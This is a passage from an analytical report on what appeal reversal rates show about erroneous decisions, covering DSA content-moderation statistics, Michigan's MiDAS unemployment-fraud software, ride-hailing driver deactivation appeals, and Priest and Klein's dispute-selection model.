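Platforms may also count different things as complaints. When people complained that Facebook had left up something they had reported, Facebook removed it only 8% of the time. Adding these complaints to the 6.7 million would lower its overall reversal rate from 27% to 22%. *Appeals by Reporters*, published by Tumblr's parent company, Automattic, lists 153 appeals that the blogging site received from people who had reported content. Tumblr classed 144 as invalid because they didn't contest any earlier decision, approved one and rejected eight. Its reversal rate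 is 11% without the invalid appeals and under 1% with them.

SHEIN users appeal by contacting customer service, according to the company's *Digital Services Act* page. If SHEIN counts routine requests, such as a seller sending in a missing document, as complaints, that would raise its reversal rate.

A platform may also reverse a decision because that costs less than reviewing the complaint. Restoring a product listing, for example, costs almost nothing and may earn a commission, whereas examining the complaint properly takes staff time. No published figures separate these reversals from corrections of real mistakes.

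Low reversal rates are just as ambiguous, because they could reflect good first decisions or poor reviews. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, doesn't let users properly explain their side or attach evidence when they appeal, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law. If the Commission is right, Meta's reviewers will often miss errors that depend on context, because they see little more than the first decision-maker saw.

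Meta took a median of 0.9 hours to decide a complaint on Facebook and Instagram. That includes any time the complaint spent in a queue, so a person can't have spent long on the typical case, but Meta doesn't publish how long its reviewers spend on each complaint.

YouTube's low reversal rate may be related to the complaints it receives. Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. The very large platforms imposed 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025. YouTube imposed 1.52 million of them, more than twice the roughly 670,000 decisions it reversed in the same period.

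If most of those complaints were unfounded, YouTube's 9.6% understates how often serious complaints succeed there. But YouTube decides which complaints are manifestly unfounded, and a reviewer could wrongly reject a user's complaints and then suspend the user for making them. An independent review of a sample of the rejected complaints would help settle whether they were unfounded or wrongly rejected.

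### How many of the decisions were automated?

Software makes most of the original decisions on the platforms that publish clear figures. In the first half of 2025, it made 81% of Facebook's 23.8 million removals of non-advertising content and 97% of its 109 million account closures. TikTok acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025 (Social Media Today). In the first half of 2026, the share was 94.1% of about 104 million removals, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026). TikTok had also cut its human moderators for the EU by about 41% since October 2024.

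These shares are not fully reliable. Platforms must also send a record of each moderation decision to a public EU database, and *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared that database with the platforms' reports. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automation but marked none of their database records as fully automated. X marked almost all of its records as involving no automation, yet reported acting on the content the day it was posted. The researchers consider it implausible that X acted that quickly without automation.

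Platforms don't report complaint outcomes separately for automated and human decisions, but Facebook's breakdown by type of content offers some indirect evidence. In the four categories where people made most of the removals (bullying, violence and incitement, hateful conduct, and graphic content), Facebook restored 12% to 22% of the posts whose removal users complained about. In the ten categories where software made most of the removals, Facebook restored 21% to 94%. The difference may arise because software makes more mistakes than people, but the categories also differ in how much judgement they need, and reviewers may be more willing to overrule a machine than a colleague.

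We need a measure other than complaints to find out how often the software errs. The common template includes the precision of platforms' automated tools, which is the share of the items a tool acts on that really break the rules. If precision is 96%, 4% of the tool's actions were wrong by whatever standard the platform used. For the five platforms with figures in both analyses, we can compare that error rate with the reversal rate.

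| Platform | Automated actions that were wrong, from the platform's reported precision | Decisions reversed after a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube (user content) | 14% | 9.6% |
| Snapchat | 6% | 11.8% |
| Facebook | 4% | 30.1% |
| Instagram | 3% | 39.9% |
| TikTok | 2.4% | 46.2% |

Ranking the platforms by reported error rate gives exactly the opposite order to ranking them by reversals, so the platform with the worst reported error rate reversed the fewest decisions. This may be chance, since there are only five platforms and each measures precision in its own way. But if the reported error rates are even roughly right, a platform's reversal rate doesn't show how often its software makes mistakes, because people choose which decisions to contest.

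TikTok's two figures are hard to reconcile even allowing for that. It reported taking about 259 million actions on its own initiative against breaches of its terms in the second half of 2025. If 2.4% of those actions were wrong, TikTok made about 6.2 million mistakes. Yet it reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, and some users with good cases presumably never complained. Some of the reversals may concern human decisions or reports that TikTok had rejected. If these don't explain the gap, either the 2.4% is too low or TikTok restored a lot of content that did break its rules.

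Platforms also report accuracy, the share of all items a tool classifies correctly. A tool can miss nearly every violation and still be close to 100% accurate, because most videos and comments break no rule and leaving them alone counts as a correct classification. YouTube, for example, reported that its tools for user content caught 0.15% of violations and were 98.9% accurate.

Some published error rates count only decisions that were reversed on appeal. TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* (2023) defined the company's error rate as the share of videos and ads reinstated after an appeal, which was about 6%. By that definition, a platform whose users never appealed would have an error rate of zero.

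Meta publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later undid. It was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. Meta acknowledges that it never undoes some mistaken actions and that some of the actions it undoes weren't mistakes. For ordinary Facebook content, the rate was higher in every EU language, from 5.9% in Slovenian to 23.1% in Italian and 24.7% in Maltese. The combined figure is probably so much lower because it includes Facebook's 105 million automated account closures. Many of those were presumably fake accounts, and few people asked for them back.

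### What happens at a dispute body?

Users submitted 14,989 disputes about the very large platforms to out-of-court bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. Of the 7,770 disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. Maynard suggests that only the strongest cases may get this far, or that platforms may be too lenient when they review their own decisions.

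There is a third possibility, which is that nobody reviewed the content. When a platform removes a post, the dispute body usually has no copy and has to ask the platform for one. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* explains, the centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour. Appeals Centre Europe is one of the certified bodies and covers six social media platforms. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it made 10,285 decisions:

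| Outcome | Decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| For the user, after reviewing the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the platform, after reviewing the content | 1,193 | 12% |
| For the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Users won 88% of these cases counting defaults, but only 59% of the 2,907 in which the centre looked at the content. Defaults happened because platforms failed to cooperate, so they aren't evidence of whether the original decisions were right.

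User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has the same problem. Eder and colleagues report that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. Among cases where it carried out a substantive legal review, the figure was 72.1%. When it needed the platform to supply restricted content, it made 66% of its decisions with information missing.

Defaults may also explain why the overturn rate at this stage seems to have risen so sharply. The European Commission reports that dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, while Maynard's figure for the second half is 85.5%. Appeals Centre Europe started taking disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and most of these end in default.

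Even the 59% combines different kinds of dispute. Most of the reviewed cases came from people or organisations that wanted a platform to take something down, and the centre agreed with them 63% of the time. Many of these cases came from campaign groups that had searched for hate speech. People who wanted their own removed content back won 52% of nearly 600 reviewed cases. The 52% is the better figure to compare with users' internal complaints about the removal of their own posts.

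People who had lost an account fared worst. They sent the centre more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but it received the relevant content and made a decision in fewer than 150. It sided with the user in 35% of those. The centre asks platforms for the last post that led to the suspension, but they sometimes say they can't find it, or they send only the user's profile text. Some platforms also argue that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside Article 21, but the centre disputes this.

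YouTube had another reason for withholding content. In Courthouse News' *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals* (2025), a spokesperson said that the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards and that YouTube would not hand over user data without an agreement that complied with EU data protection law. The objection had some basis, since a removed video can contain personal information about its maker and other people, but withholding content left users with almost no outside review. By August 2025 the centre had decided only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*. The two sides have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has begun to send content.

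### Do platforms carry out the decisions?

User Rights asks platforms what they did after each decision. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights had recommended in nearly 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms.

Staff of User Rights and Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice, co-wrote the summary that reports these rates. They have an interest in presenting dispute bodies as useful, although a 13% success rate with Meta does little to support that view. The measure also favors the platforms, because it includes cases where User Rights agreed with the platform and nothing needed to change.

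A stricter measure is how often complainants got what they had asked for, which was in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta. These figures include cases in which the platform backed down early. When User Rights opens a case, it sends the platform the user's explanation and invites it to reconsider, and the platform backed down at this stage in 35.8% of completed cases. It may have done so because the explanation included something its own review had missed, or because conceding was easier than contesting the case.

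Appeals Centre Europe has less complete information, because platforms don't consistently tell it what they did with its decisions. It sent Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from three organisations that monitor hate speech, and it knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. In the other cases, the platforms rejected the decision or didn't reply.

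TikTok doesn't always comply either, despite its record with User Rights. In March 2026 a media charity disputed a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to fake a newsreader's words about the war in Ukraine. The centre decided the video broke TikTok's rules, but it was still online in mid-April.

Meta sometimes complies with the centre's decisions. In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude. The photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. The centre sided with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

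The DSA also requires platforms to publish the share of dispute-body decisions they carry out, so researchers could compare Meta's own figure with the 13% from User Rights. The comparison would be useful only if it separated decisions made after a review from defaults. Ignoring a reviewed decision means rejecting an independent judgement that the platform was wrong, but a platform that ignores a default may be leaving a correct moderation decision in place.

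## How often are automated benefit decisions and driver suspensions reversed?

Insurers and platforms rarely review decisions that nobody appealed. Michigan's unemployment agency did so after its software had accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and it reversed about 70% of nearly 63,000 uncontested penalties. Published success rates for ride-hailing drivers who lose their accounts range from about 5% to 90%, largely because the rates cover different groups of drivers.

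### How Michigan's software found fraud

In October 2013 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a $47 million computer system, to run unemployment benefits and detect fraud. Fraud meant misleading the agency on purpose, but MiDAS could not judge intent, according to *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, a December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants.

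According to the court, MiDAS checked for mismatches between the wages employers had reported and the benefits people had claimed, and sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire when it found one. Claimants who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and those who used the post had 14. If no answer came, MiDAS recorded a finding of intentional fraud. It did the same if the claimant ticked certain answers, even if she also wrote that she hadn't meant to give false information. It usually made these findings at night, then sent a demand for the overpaid money plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. After 30 days without an appeal, it began collecting, first from tax refunds and then from wages.

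Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the five, had stopped drawing benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case against her, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She didn't answer it, and later admitted that she sometimes deleted the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. A year later the agency demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380.

People who did open their letters could still struggle to appeal. The agency sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. It explained why it thought it had overpaid the claimant, but not why it thought she had lied. It also didn't mention that she could appeal late if she had a good reason, even though many people first heard of the finding after the deadline.

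The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit was less critical of the agency in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The majority noted that the four remaining claimants had all received notices naming the employer, the period and how to protest, and that the agency took nothing from them until months or years later. It held two agency supervisors immune from the claims without deciding whether the notices were constitutional.

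### The judges who spotted the fault

Claimants who appealed could get a hearing before an administrative law judge from outside the unemployment agency. Some of these judges identified what was wrong with MiDAS within months of its launch.

In April 2014 Judge Winston Wheaton threw out a finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, and blamed a glitch in the new system. Kester had correctly reported quitting his job, and the agency's own representative conceded at the hearing that he had committed no fraud. In January 2015 another judge explained that MiDAS couldn't read documents claimants had faxed, because a separate system stored the scans. The Detroit Free Press obtained these rulings, and its article appears in Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*.

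Each ruling helped only one claimant, and the agency left the software running for more than 15 months after Kester's. By April 2015, over 26,000 appeals were waiting for a judge. The agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff warned the director that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. Even then, the director told the U.S. Department of Labor that she knew of no rule against automating fraud findings. The department formally disagreed that November.

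Michele Gilman, a law professor, argues in *Code and Consequences* (2026) that individual hearings can't deal with a fault that affects thousands of people at once. Michigan's experience supports her, though the hearings did produce enough evidence for the agency to detect the fault by reading the rulings together and counting how often it lost.

The state's Auditor General found that judges had affirmed the agency's fraud findings only 8% of the time, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The other 92% includes cases that judges modified, dismissed or sent back to the agency, so it isn't strictly a reversal rate. Judges sided with the agency in only 21% of cases unrelated to fraud, so its problems weren't limited to the fraud rules.

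### What the 93% covers

The best-known number about MiDAS, that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from the agency's own review, carried out under pressure from Congressman Sander Levin. By January 2017 the agency had re-examined 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone. It upheld 1,462 and overturned 20,965, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

The 93% leaves out about 30,000 other findings, in which staff had also played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed only about 7,000 of those by early January 2017, according to its *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). Writers often apply the 93% to everyone MiDAS accused. Gilman does so, as does Gretchen Carr in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

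The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the complete results in August 2017 in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*. They cover penalties from October 2013 to August 2015 that nobody had appealed.

| Findings | Who looked at them again | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings that claimants appealed | Administrative law judges | Not reported | 8% affirmed |
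| Computer-only findings in the first review | The agency | 22,427 | 93% reversed |
| All unappealed computer-only findings | The agency | 40,195 | 85% reversed |
| Unappealed findings that also went to an investigator | The agency | 22,589 | 44% reversed |
| All unappealed findings | The agency | 62,784 | 70% reversed |

The agency did not explain why it counted 22,427 computer-only cases in January and 40,195 in August. If the August group includes the January group, the agency reversed about 74% of the added cases, so the August reversal rate of 85% summarizes the software's record better than the January rate of 93%.

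The state's review reversed 43,928 penalties in total, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. Appeals had settled another 4,955 cases, or about 7% of all the penalties. Even if all of those appeals had succeeded, they would account for only about a tenth of the penalties eventually undone. Without the review, the rest would have stood, and a reversal rate would have missed them because it doesn't count people who never appeal.

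### Were these people innocent?

A claimant whose fraud finding was reversed may still have owed money. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency maintained that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to cheat. The agency had an interest in saying so, but its claim fits the way MiDAS worked, since software that can't judge intent will treat an honest mistake as fraud.

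In other cases there may have been no overpayment. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and when the agency didn't know which weeks somebody had worked, it spread the total evenly. Suppose a roofer earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses his job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging gives him $500 in every week, so he appears to have hidden wages in all eight weeks he claimed. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which Gilman discusses alongside MiDAS, similarly raised welfare debts by averaging people's annual income.

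Averaging was the reason for 72% of the reversals in an interim count of cases with staff involvement, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Department of Labor had since forbidden the practice, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, and many didn't bother to. Some of the people it cleared may have worked while claiming benefits, so the 70% is best read as the share of penalties the agency could not justify once it had to follow the rules.

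### Did involving staff help?

The agency reversed 85% of the findings that the computer made alone and 44% of those that also went to an investigator. This difference does not necessarily mean that investigators roughly halved the errors.

There are reasons to doubt it. The agency may have sent investigators the cases with stronger evidence. Staff also used the same decision rules as the software, so an unanswered questionnaire led to a fraud finding whichever of them decided the case. A person who must apply the software's rule can catch a wrong address or a missing fax, but can't question whether failing to answer proves fraud.

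It is also unclear how much some of these people did. In the case of another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the findings. But the decisive steps were labeled "batch" in the computer log, meaning they were automatic, and they took place seconds apart between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

CSG, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had suggested instead that MiDAS recommend a decision and an examiner make it. Examiners would have needed a manager's approval to reject the software's recommendation, but not to accept it. This would have put a human in every case, but it would also have made accepting the recommendation easier than rejecting it.

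After August 2015 the agency said trained staff investigated and decided every fraud case. John Philo, a lawyer who represented claimants, doubted it. In Michigan Public's *Rep. Levin* he described dozens of hearings at which the employee who had signed the fraud finding told the judge there was no basis for it. Philo was on the claimants' side, and an employee can change her mind when she hears new evidence. Still, if it happened as often as he says, employees probably signed some of those findings before anyone had looked for evidence.

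### What Michigan paid

The state said it would refund $20.8 million after the 2017 review. It had also dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*. Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on a discrepancy detected by a computer.

Compensation for the wider damage took much longer. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced that a court had given final approval to a class action settlement in January 2024. The settlement was worth $20 million and came nearly nine years after the lawsuit began. Michigan's Supreme Court had restricted the case to people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015, which excluded many people MiDAS had accused earlier. Of the 8,205 people who qualified, 3,206 filed a claim, according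 to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement*.

A second class action concerned the appeals themselves. According to Claim Depot's *State of Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency $55M Settlement for Improper Collection Claims*, it covered people the agency had collected money from while their appeal was pending, after they had tried to appeal but couldn't get through, or after the agency had deleted their appeal or failed to process it. The case dates from the pandemic, years after the agency had switched off automatic fraud findings. The parties proposed a $55 million settlement, and the judge scheduled the final hearing for April 2025, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *New date set for final hearing in pandemic-era class action against UIA* (2025).

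### When a driver loses the app

Uber and Lyft drivers in the United States are usually independent contractors, so the companies deactivate their accounts rather than fire them, with much the same effect. The reasons for deactivation range from an expired licence to a passenger's report of assault.

Uber defines deactivation more narrowly, as permanent loss of access, in *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026). The company says that most access problems are temporary and often end when the driver updates a document or completes a background check. A driver who regains access by sending in a new insurance certificate hasn't shown that Uber made a mistake, and a reversal rate that includes such cases will look much better than one limited to permanent bans.

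The share of these decisions made by algorithms is unknown. None of the American figures separate decisions made by software from those made by staff. Researchers often describe deactivation as algorithmic firing, but Uber has said that humans control its evaluation process and that a person considers every appeal. The Dutch regulator, however, concluded that the company had automated some deactivations.

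### Ninety per cent or five per cent in New York?

*New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) reports very different success rates published by two organisations for New York City.

The Independent Drivers Guild says it got more than 4,000 drivers reinstated in 2024, or 90% of the cases it opened. The Guild represents drivers, receives part of its funding from Uber, and helped develop the panel that reviews Uber deactivations.

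The other figure comes from the Asian American Legal Defense and Education Fund, a civil rights group. It analysed nearly 350 surveys that the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a rival drivers' organisation, had collected from deactivated drivers. Of the 154 Uber drivers who had appealed, 95% said they were still locked out.

| | Guild | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers counted | Those whose cases the Guild opened in 2024, about 4,400 | 154 deactivated Uber drivers who had appealed |
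| How they appealed | With the Guild's help | To Uber directly or through the Guild |
| Drivers likely to be missing | Those accused of theft or assault, whom the panel doesn't accept, and those who never went to the Guild | Those who got their accounts back quickly and had no reason to fill in a survey |
| Back on the app | 90% | 5% |

Both figures could be accurate. If the Guild opened about 4,400 cases in a year and won 90% of them, about 440 drivers still did not get their accounts back. The survey found about 146 Uber drivers who had appealed without success. The Guild's losses alone could account for that many, and some of these drivers had appealed to Uber without its help.

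The Guild nevertheless attacked the survey. Its president said it was unclear where the responses had come from and suggested that the organisers might have been victims of fraud. Lyft said the results weren't representative of its drivers in the city. Lyft's objection is fair, because the Alliance did not randomly sample everyone who had appealed. But the Guild's caseload isn't a random sample either, and the Guild has not said how many of its 4,000 drivers only needed to replace a lapsed document.

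The two organisations also disagreed about a bill before the city council in October 2025, which would stop the companies from deactivating drivers without just cause, meaning a good reason that the companies would have to prove. The Alliance supported the bill, but the Guild argued that it would weaken the appeal process the Guild had negotiated with Uber, and opposed it. Each organisation therefore had a reason to publish its number.

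Uber could clear up most of the uncertainty about its driver suspensions by publishing how many drivers it permanently deactivates, how many appeal and how those appeals are decided, broken down by reason. So far it has said that fewer than 2% of its New York drivers were permanently deactivated in the first half of 2025. That figure doesn't show how many of those drivers appealed or won.

### Does it help to have a representative?

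Seattle has better data. A city law that took effect in July 2021 let drivers challenge a deactivation before a neutral arbitrator, with free help from a centre run by the Drivers Union. Researchers at the University of Washington evaluated the law in *Deactivation with and without Representation*, using about 1,400 of the centre's cases, a survey of 134 drivers and focus groups with 16.

About 80% of the drivers the union helped got their accounts back, according to *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023). More than half of the cases involved minor problems, such as an expired licence, a scan sent in place of an original document or a false result from an automated background check. About 44% concerned safety, including passenger complaints.

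*FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025), a paper about software that the union uses, cites this study as showing that platforms overturn 80% of deactivations on appeal. Later, the paper limits that figure to drivers who qualified for representation. Lyft objected that the study left out drivers who had used the company's own review process.

Despite the report's title, the published findings don't include a reversal rate for drivers without a representative. The researchers did find that the companies' call centres and local offices were often unhelpful to these drivers, especially immigrants who didn't read or speak English well. According to the union's press release, published as The Stand's *UW study* (2023), 80% of surveyed drivers said they could reach a helpful person at the union's centre, while 23% strongly agreed that they could resolve an unjust deactivation with the companies.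 The two figures aren't directly comparable, because reaching a helpful person is easier than resolving a case and the 23% excludes drivers who merely agreed.

Even a much lower reversal rate for unrepresented drivers wouldn't prove that representation caused the difference, because the union may have turned away weak cases. Seattle drivers also had a representative who often spoke their language, a rule that the company needed just cause, and access to an arbitrator if the company refused to reverse the suspension. A company might reverse a suspension because of the arbitrator, regardless of who represented the driver. When the centre had more eligible drivers than its staff could help, it could have chosen at random whom to help first, and researchers could then have compared how many in each group were back at work two months later.

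The study's finding about race raises a similar problem. The companies deactivated white drivers and drivers of colour at similar rates, but drivers of colour who went to the centre got their accounts back more often. The researchers concluded that the companies had more often deactivated drivers of colour over problems that were easy to resolve. That is plausible, but the union's help may also have made a bigger difference to drivers who had struggled with the companies' English-language channels. If so, the higher reversal rate would partly reflect the appeal rather than the original decision.

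### What is a reversal worth after 111 days?

Among the Seattle drivers who got their accounts back, the median suspension lasted 111 days. In the survey, 87% of drivers said they relied on income from driving for basic needs.

Anwar Abdella had driven for Uber for almost ten years when, by his account, a drunk passenger attacked him and he drove off. The police decided that he wasn't at fault, but Uber had already deactivated him in September 2022. Uber replied to him the following March, after the union had stepped in, and reactivated his account in August. A table of appeal outcomes would count his appeal as successful, even though he still couldn't drive because Uber first had to process his updated documents.

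Back pay can make up for some of this. Rao and colleagues explain that under the Seattle law and the state law that replaced it, a driver whose deactivation was unwarranted can claim his average daily earnings from the previous 12 weeks for each day he was locked out, plus 12% interest. If the company neither provides earnings records nor accepts the driver's own, the rate is $200 a day. A driver who had earned $8,400 in those 12 weeks would get $100 a day, or $11,100 before interest for a 111-day suspension.

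Most drivers seem to have received far less. The union reports about $3.5 million in payments and over 1,400 reactivated drivers, an average of roughly $2,500 each. Many had probably let a document lapse and weren't owed anything, and others may have settled for less to get back to work sooner. Losses were also hard to prove, because drivers often had to show the union their weekly earnings in the app, and the company had locked some of them out of it.

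The appeal process under Washington's state law also excludes deactivations over alleged discrimination, harassment, assault or deliberate fraud, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*. False accusations of these kinds do drivers the most harm.

In Michigan, many people whose penalties the agency reversed got no money back. In the interim count of cases with staff involvement, the agency owed a refund in only 13% of reversals. In the others, it had often never collected the penalty. But an unpaid penalty could still ruin somebody's credit or push them into bankruptcy, and more than a thousand of the people MiDAS accused went bankrupt, according to Gilman. Winning an appeal did not always stop the bills. The agency accused Blanche Jackson of Detroit of fraud after it had turned off automatic findings. She appealed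 and won, and then received a bill for $4,000.

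## What does a reversal rate say about how many decisions were wrong?

A reversal rate depends partly on how many decisions were wrong, but also on who appeals, what they add to the file and how willing the reviewer is to reverse a decision. Judges in Michigan upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, and the agency later reversed 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 82% of the denials that patients appealed in 2019, but outside experts judged only 13% of a random sample of that year's denials, appealed or not, to be wrong. The results on appeal were similar in the two cases, so they could not have been used to predict how different the results would be beyond the appealed cases.

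### Does a reversal mean there was a mistake?

Appeal reviewers often see information that the first decision-maker didn't. After HHS OIG reported the 95% reversal rate for skilled nursing denials, AHIP, the insurers' trade association, said that doctors' offices often supply information that was missing from the first request, according to Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency made the same point in 2017, after judges had reversed or modified its decision in 41% of the appeals they decided in the year to September 2016. It said that people often brought facts to a hearing that the agency had never seen.

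When an insurer reverses a refusal after receiving new documents, whether the refusal was an error depends on the standard. If a doctor's office forgets to attach a scan, the refusal may be correct given the file, even though the patient qualifies for the treatment. But new documents don't prove that the original ones were inadequate. In one case from 2019, an insurer refused a CT scan to a patient with endometrial cancer, then approved it five weeks later, after the provider appealed and sent more information. Physicians who reviewed the file for the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) concluded that the original request had already contained enough information.

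Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, suggests making insurers give a reason for every reversal (Connole, 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*). That would help, although insurers would be judging their own decisions, and citing new information is less embarrassing than admitting a mistake.

An organisation may also reverse a refusal because fighting the appeal would cost more than the care. Appeal reviewers make mistakes too. In the invented year at Dana's insurer, 800 of the 1,000 appealed refusals were wrong. The reviewers reversed 600 refusals, including 40 that had been correct. Their 60% reversal rate was lower than the error rate among appealed refusals (80%) and three times the error rate among all refusals (20%).

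### Priest and Klein's argument about who goes to court

The 80% and the 20% differ because people with good cases are more likely to appeal. Legal scholars have studied a similar problem since Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, asked which lawsuits go to trial and which settle.

Their model places every dispute on a line. In a negligence case, the position depends on how careless the defendant was, and the law sets a cut-off. The plaintiff wins if the case falls beyond the cut-off and loses otherwise. Both sides know where the cut-off is, but neither knows exactly where the case falls. Each side estimates the position and uses that estimate to work out the probability that the plaintiff will win. The errors in both sides' estimates follow normal distributions of the same width.

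Call the plaintiff's probability *p* and the defendant's *d*. If the court would award damages of *J*, the plaintiff expects to get *p* × *J* from a trial, minus her costs, and the defendant expects to pay *d* × *J* plus his. Some settlement will suit them both unless the plaintiff is so much more optimistic than the defendant that the difference outweighs what they would save by settling. Priest and Klein assume that the two sides always settle when such a sum exists, so a case goes to trial only if

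*p* − *d* > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

where *C* is the two sides' combined cost of a trial and *S* their combined cost of settling. If the damages are $100,000 and a trial costs $30,000 more than a settlement, the plaintiff's estimate has to exceed the defendant's by more than 30 percentage points.

Klerman and Lee show in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* why this favours close cases. A plaintiff who thinks her case falls exactly on the cut-off gives herself a 50% chance of winning. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation less favourable to her puts her chance at 16%. The gap is 34 points, so with the costs above they go to trial. If the plaintiff's estimate is instead two standard deviations short of the cut-off, and the defendant's is again one standard deviation lower, she puts her chance at about 2% and he puts it at 0.1%. They disagree about the facts as much as before, but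 both are nearly certain that he would win, so the gap is only about 2 points and they settle.

As both sides' estimates become more accurate, the cases that reach trial cluster more tightly around the cut-off. About half fall on each side, so plaintiffs win about 50% of trials. In the model this happens whether 10% or 90% of all the original disputes deserved to succeed, provided both sides have the same amount at stake. If the defendant has more at stake, as when a doctor accused of malpractice may also lose her reputation, the model predicts that plaintiffs will win less than half the time.

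The 50% prediction has not held up well. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, supplied the missing proofs and found that the prediction follows from the model as the parties' forecasting errors shrink towards zero. But real forecasts are far less accurate than that. Judges dispose of many US cases without a trial, so Priest and Klein were wrong to infer from a trial rate of about 1% that the other 99% settled. Klerman and Lee consider about two-thirds a better estimate of the settlement rate. They also argue that win rates can provide some information about the underlying cases, for instance when the rates change over time.

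Researchers broadly agree on Priest and Klein's more modest claim that the cases people fight to the end are not a random sample, but the direction of the selection varies. David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts review malpractice files, including settled ones. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of those that didn't, so defendants were settling the strong claims. Klerman found the opposite in thirteenth-century criminal prosecutions, where judges for a time took jury verdicts even in cases the parties had settled. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the cases that hadn't settled and 37% in those that had. A study of New York City injury lawyers' records found almost no selection by the value of the case. So we can't correct a win rate by a standard amount, or even assume we know which way to correct it.

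### Where the model doesn't fit

It is sensible for both defendants and insurers to concede strong cases, but this lowers plaintiffs' win rate because settled lawsuits are left out of it, whereas it raises the reversal rate because conceded appeals count as reversals. This may be one reason why insurers' reversal rates in Medicare Advantage are so far above 50%.

The model also depends on people being able to judge their own chances, but a survey cited by KFF found that many people who had been refused care didn't even know how to appeal. Who appeals then depends heavily on who has a persistent doctor or a relative with time to help. In an internal appeal, the insurer also reviews its own decision, so the two sides aren't predicting a third party's verdict.

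External appeals come closer, because an independent reviewer decides them. New York's reviewers reversed 46.7% of denials. The similarity to Priest and Klein's 50% may be a coincidence, because there is usually no bargaining over a settlement and the rate ranged from 30% to 78% depending on the kind of case. Averaging very different cases can easily produce a rate near 50%.

### Between 9% and 98%

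Without a model of who appeals, we can still work out which error rates are possible. Suppose that patients appeal a share *a* of all denials and that reviewers reverse a share *r* of those. Assume for now that every reversal corrects a wrong denial and that every upheld denial was sound. Appeals have then exposed errors in *a* × *r* of all denials. Nobody has reviewed the remaining 1 − *a*, and anything from none to all of them could be wrong. So

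*a* × *r* ≤ error rate ≤ *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*)

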